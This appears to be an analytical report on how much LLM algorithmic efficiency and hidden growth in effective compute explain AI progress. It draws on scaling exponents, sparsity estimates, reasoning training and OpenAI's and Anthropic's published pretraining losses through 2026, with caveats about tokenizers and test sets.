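Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most of the changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer.

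The missing gains appeared when they varied the compute. They compared transformers with the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased:

- LSTM: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.067
- Transformer: reducible loss ∝ C^−0.093

Reducible loss is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Because the exponents differ, the gap grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and to about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute of 2017.

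The other large gain came from replacing the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on model size with that of Hoffmann and colleagues, which also matters more in larger runs. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total gain breaks down as follows:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of parameters and training tokens | 3.7 times |
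| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

This is 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used less than 10¹⁸ operations. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 36,000, even if the predictions are fixed to the measured results at the small end. The finding that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more reliable than any of the multipliers.

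That finding counts against the argument that efficiency hid growth after GPT-4. OpenAI already had the transformer, and Hoffmann and colleagues had published their correction a year before GPT-4 came out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes that correction as a one-time fix of a mistake. Later models keep gaining efficiency relative to an LSTM simply because they use more compute, but neither the transformer nor the correction gives them any gain relative to GPT-4. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger MoE transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to dense transformers.

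The historical threefold rate therefore came partly from growing compute, so it is not a safe estimate for a period when compute is nearly flat. The "everything else" row gives only 1.09-fold a year, which is too low because it leaves out data and post-training. Epoch AI also points out that models kept improving when training compute hardly grew, which better data can explain but scale-dependent methods cannot.

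The distortion is smaller for a company that compares each model with its predecessor. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a developer uses 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the multiplier is 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the developer could train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the multiplier is 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation. If so, the tenfold figure is somewhat too high for a year without extra compute.

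### How much can sparsity account for?

Sparsity can explain part of the gain, but a developer gets most of its benefit only once, when switching from a dense design. Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate from the literature that sparsity halves the compute needed. The estimated saving is larger if a model's dense-equivalent size is a geometric mean of its active and total parameters, with two thirds of the weight on the total. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so an equally good dense model would need 18^⅔, or about 7, times V3's active parameter count. Training that dense model on the same number of tokens would take about seven times the compute.

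The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, for the two and a half years after GPT-4.

| Change in design | Compute saved | Share of a 16-fold gain (3 times a year) | Share of an 88-fold gain (6 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense to sparse, figure from the literature | 2 times | 25% | 15% |
| Dense to a sparsity factor of 18 | 7 times | 70% | 43% |
| From GPT-4's reported 6.6 to 18 | 2 times | 24% | 15% |

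The last row applies to growth since GPT-4, which was reportedly already sparse. Greater sparsity probably accounts for no more than a quarter of the gain at the frontier. It matters more for a developer that switched from dense to sparse models during this period. It contributes nothing to Patel and Han's result, which compares only dense recipes.

### Post-training in the multiplier

Benchmarks test finished models, so a multiplier based on them counts gains from later stages as pretraining gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

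Their scores for three OpenAI models give an idea of how much this matters:

| Model | Ability score | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | No |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 2.09 | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | Yes |

GPT-4.5 gained 0.49 over GPT-4. If it used ten times the compute, compute alone should have added 0.39 at the average value of k. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to a multiplier of 1.9 over two years, whereas a sixfold annual gain would have produced a multiplier of more than 30. With the lower k from the Llama 3.1 family, the multiplier rises to 6, still far below 30. GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 in six months, very likely with less compute than GPT-4.5, which corresponds to a multiplier of at least 28.

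OpenAI's efficiency gains appear to have come mostly from reasoning training and only slightly from pretraining. This is a rough check on a few models, and GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually inefficient run. However, its scores were consistent with a fourfold annual gain when compared with those of Meta's Llama 3 models.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Dividing the 88-fold gain by 10 to remove their effect leaves about 9-fold, or 2.4-fold a year, close to the 1.9-fold from Patel and Han's experiments. Effective pretraining compute would then have reached about 26 times GPT-4's by September 2025, rather than 265 times. A more direct test would use pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect.

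### Anthropic's account

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家, McCandlish agreed and added that compute was a poorer guide to the pace of frontier progress than outsiders expected. Both men can see training records that outsiders cannot. Their claim also supports Anthropic's argument at the time that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs.

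For the leading models, outside estimates mostly agree with Kaplan. These models' training compute grew by at most 1.55-fold a year up to September 2025, so efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year would account for 71% to 80% of the growth in effective compute. *my picture of the present in ai* puts algorithms' share of overall AI progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. For the largest runs, whose compute grew 3.8-fold a year up to Grok 4, the share would be only 45% to 57%. Kaplan was writing about capabilities, which include the effects of post-training, so his statement does not establish how much more efficient pretraining became.

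Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to find out which ideas work, and small tests are not enough. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to describe this dependence:

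software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With the same labour, four times as much research compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast. You estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. If research gets a constant share of that spending, this effect alone is large. Whitfill and colleagues similarly assume in their forecasts that a slowdown in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms.

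McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. In Greenblatt's formula, that would raise the labour term, but each doubling of labour would speed up progress by less than half unless research compute also grew.

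## Do published loss figures show hidden growth in pretraining?

OpenAI's published losses show little hidden growth in pretraining between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2's base model predicted text about as well as GPT-4's had almost three years earlier. If OpenAI's methods became much more efficient over that period, it must have used the gains to make models cheaper. OpenAI's loss then fell steeply in 2026. Anthropic's loss seems to have kept falling before 2026, so OpenAI's plateau may not hold for other developers. Both companies measured loss on their own private code. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which makes the comparison between GPT-4 and its later models less certain.

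### Why loss is a useful test

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, their negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%.

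Kaplan notes that loss, unlike benchmark scores, does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Loss falls as effective compute grows, whether the developer adds chips or improves its methods. Loss figures can't be used to separate the two, but the claim of hidden growth is about their combined effect. If training compute only tripled from March 2023 to September 2025 while efficiency rose three- to sixfold a year, effective compute grew 47- to 265-fold, and loss should have fallen noticeably.

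Outsiders had no losses from a leading closed developer to check this against until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a basis for common limits on development. Pachocki regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### OpenAI's figures

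OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and overfeed.news gives the same numbers. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an AI-written summary of Kaplan's response, gives more precise figures for four later models. The table's entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are based on *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), which compares them with earlier models on OpenAI's chart.

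The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for the finished model.

| Model | Release | Loss of the base model | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 113 (June 2023 version) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 138 |
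| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | 153 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | 159 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built both reasoning models on GPT-4o's base model or a slightly updated one. The period of flat loss therefore probably includes fewer pretraining runs than models. GPT-4.5 is the clear exception, and also the only model of the period that OpenAI is thought to have trained with about ten times GPT-4's compute.

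Losses below 0.8 came later. OpenAI says that an unnamed model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

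Even the slow rate of 0.022 a year overstates how quickly the loss fell after GPT-4. Over the roughly three years before the break, that rate adds up to a drop of about 0.07, which is less than the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by about 0.004 a year.

### How much growth could a flat loss conceal?

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 gives a rough way to convert loss into effective compute. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower. If OpenAI used ten times the compute and its methods did not improve, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.034. If its methods also improved, effective compute grew more than tenfold, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 0.034.

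The table shows this calculation for three rates of improvement. The third column gives the expected loss in September 2025 for a model with three times GPT-4's training compute. The last column converts o3's loss into growth in effective compute since GPT-4.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Fall in loss per tenfold effective compute | Expected loss, September 2025 | Growth implied by o3's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
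| None | 0.034 | 0.894 | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 0.017 | 0.881 | 2.9 times |
| 6 times | 0.013 | 0.878 | 4.0 times |

With efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year, a leading model from September 2025 should have nearly matched GPT-4.5. But GPT-5.2, released three months later, was still close to GPT-4.

The loss of o3 implies that pretraining compute grew a few times at most, far less than 47- to 265-fold. GPT-4's loss is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.905 to 0.915, which widens the range for o3 to between 1.3 and 7 times. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate. If the true figure was higher, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less, and o3's implied growth is larger. But even if GPT-4.5 used 26 times GPT-4's compute, the top of the range from hardware estimates, o3's implied growth would rise only to between 2 and 5 times.

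The figures are therefore evidence against a large hidden rise in the effective scale of OpenAI's main models. They are weaker evidence of how efficient its methods had become, because a company can use better methods without lowering the loss.

### Did OpenAI spend its efficiency gains on cheaper models?

A developer whose methods become more efficient can keep the loss the same instead of training a better model. It can use the gain to reach that loss with less compute, or to overtrain a smaller model that is cheaper to serve.

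GPT-4o fits this explanation well. Erdil estimated that it had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, and by late 2024 OpenAI charged a sixth as much for its output tokens. In the earlier example, halving a 100-billion-parameter model raised the training compute needed to reach the same loss by a quarter. Three such halvings would roughly double the compute, and the increase probably grows with each one. If efficiency tripled every year, it would have risen 3.6-fold in the 14 months between the two releases, enough to offset the extra compute for a much smaller model and still lower the loss slightly.

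The explanation is harder to apply to GPT-5.2, because 33 months separate it from GPT-4. If OpenAI used its gains only to save training compute, GPT-5.2 would have needed the following amount to match GPT-4's loss:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Gain over 33 months | Compute needed to match GPT-4's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han's experiments) | 6 times | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 21 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
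| 6 times | 138 times | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The first figure is close to DeepSeek-V3's compute, so it is believable for a model that OpenAI wanted to serve cheaply. The last is half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which is very hard to believe of a flagship model. Overtraining would raise all three figures, since part of the gain would go into cheaper serving. But the sixfold rate would be plausible only if overtraining used up most of a 138-fold gain.

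OpenAI probably used a moderate gain in pretraining efficiency to make cheaper models rather than better base models. The sixfold estimate includes gains from reasoning training, so the loss should not have reflected all of it. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI was reaching the same loss with less and less compute.

### The steep fall of 2026

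Raschka thinks OpenAI's data support his view that pretraining never plateaued and only became less exciting than reinforcement learning. That is true of the period as a whole, but he said it in 2025, when it fit poorly with OpenAI's losses, which had been flat except for GPT-4.5. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, and that pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

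A reader of METR's analysis, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information explains most of the sudden change:

- OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw calls common knowledge.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
- OpenAI had by then built up far more computing power than its pretraining runs were using, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

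gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. That would leave five to six months between Spud and the later model, enough time for one of the largest runs, which outsiders usually estimate take three to four months. gw considers this account the default explanation, though not a certain one, and faults METR for leaving it out.

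If gw is right, some growth was hidden before 2026, but in OpenAI's research and data centres rather than in its models. GPT-4.5 was a real scale-up in the middle of the two years, so "failed" must mean that OpenAI could not turn such a run into a successful main product.

The size of the fall is harder to explain than its timing. At 0.034 per tenfold increase in compute, the drop of 0.15 from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 26,000 times GPT-4's compute, whereas by Nesov's figures the largest training systems became about 140 times as fast between 2022 and 2026. If methods also improved threefold a year before GPT-4.5, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by much less, and the drop would require an implausible increase of more than eight orders of magnitude.

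GPT-4.5 may be a poor reference point. Its benchmark scores resembled those of an efficient model with only three times GPT-4's compute. If its loss reflects the same inefficiency, a tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by about 0.071, and reaching 0.76 takes roughly 130 times GPT-4's effective compute. Delayed scale-up and two years of stored research could plausibly account for that increase. But this makes the flat years look even flatter, because a 47-fold rise in effective compute by September 2025 would have brought the loss down to 0.79.

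OpenAI seems to credit new methods for part of the fall in loss. According to overfeed.news, it says a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. It also extrapolates to losses of 0.68 to 0.70, though Aubard notes that Pachocki does not know what abilities would appear at those losses.

### Problems with the measurement

#### The tokenizer

A tokenizer divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that vocabulary size can change the loss even when two models are equally capable. thezvi reports a concern that the published loss figures may not correct for the switch.

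A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If o200k divided OpenAI's test code into 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4's tokenizer, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 per GPT-4 token, an improvement of 0.051 instead of 0.006. Even a 1% difference in the number of tokens would change the loss by about 0.009, which is more than the published gap between the two models.

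An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore hide real growth between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not after that if OpenAI kept the new tokenizer. GPT-5.2 came out 19 months after GPT-4o, and its loss was apparently no lower. A threefold annual gain would have compounded to nearly sixfold in that time. The conversion from GPT-4.5 also holds if GPT-4o replaces GPT-4 as the starting point. If we use Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4o and assume GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.037.

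#### The test set

OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. This should not distort the ranking of the models much, because they all predicted the same text and an unusually easy or difficult passage affects them all. The bigger weakness is that one company's code may not represent text in general.

A developer can lower its loss on code by adding more code to the training text. Raschka mentions the share of code as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. Loss on code would then overstate growth in effective compute for other kinds of text. A larger share of code could help explain why the loss fell so far in 2026. Newer models may also have written some of the test code, which related models would probably find easier to predict. But the possibility of adding more code makes the earlier plateau more surprising, because programming was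 a major market for OpenAI by 2025 and the company had good reason to improve its models on code.

According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan raises the related problem that a developer can change the loss by arranging the training or formatting the test differently.

Toby Ord, who argued in 2025 that the scale-up of pretraining had stalled, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. The tokenizer might explain the flat part of the curve, and the amount of code might explain the steep part, but no one has shown that either does.

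### Why the capability indices tell a different story

The loss and the capabilities index diverge in two periods. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's loss stayed flat while the index rose quickly. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses but are 27 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores nine points lower.

Reinforcement learning explains this first disagreement well. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic a year later and caused the same speed-up there.

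The second disagreement is more puzzling, because OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026 but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching acceleration. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the loss fell by about as much as it had from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The index rose by 5.4 points in those four and a half months, or about 15 a year, which is hardly faster than before.

In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons productively for longer can score higher even if its base model is no better, and both indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models may have improved through this skill at first and through better pretraining later. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

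This could explain the missing break, but only if the gains from longer reasoning happened to slow just as pretraining sped up. Another explanation is that the indices tend to rise in a straight line even when the underlying rate of progress changes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests this could happen because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, or because developers train their models with the benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues, who combined benchmarks in a similar way, wrote that a single number cannot cleanly capture what models can do. The missing break is therefore weak evidence that the fall in loss was spurious.

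### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's published losses for Anthropic show the same separation between pretraining and ability within one product line. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (known as 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses. They score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The losses are consistent with Ord's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the same base model as its predecessor. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's general finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased ability but hardly changed the loss.

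Anthropic's loss curve differs from OpenAI's over a longer period. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss was already falling. This earlier decline makes Anthropic more likely than OpenAI to have had growth that compute figures alone would miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably took between one and five times GPT-4's compute, and most Claude models of 2026 took less than five times. If the loss kept falling with so little extra compute, better methods and data must explain much of the decline. The sources do not give Anthropic's individual losses, so its growth in effective compute cannot be calculated from them.

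METR also studied Anthropic's index scores, including those of unreleased models. dprkay quotes METR's conclusion that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, but points out that this might rule out only a lasting change in the growth rate, not a single jump in compute with Mythos. dprkay finds it hard not to assume such a jump, given how much better Mythos was than Opus 4.7.

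Nobody can tell from the two curves which company has the better base model. Each company tested its models on its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict than the other's, and their models divide text into tokens differently. Outsiders also don't know the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data, so they cannot calculate how much further the loss could fall.

Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable, but they also depend on the tokenizer. If one company's tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens, its losses are about 11% higher and fall about 11% faster. Dividing the slope after a break by the slope before it removes this effect. OpenAI's ratio is about seven, much larger than Anthropic's. But a company that barely improved before the break will have a high ratio even if its later progress is no faster than its rival's.
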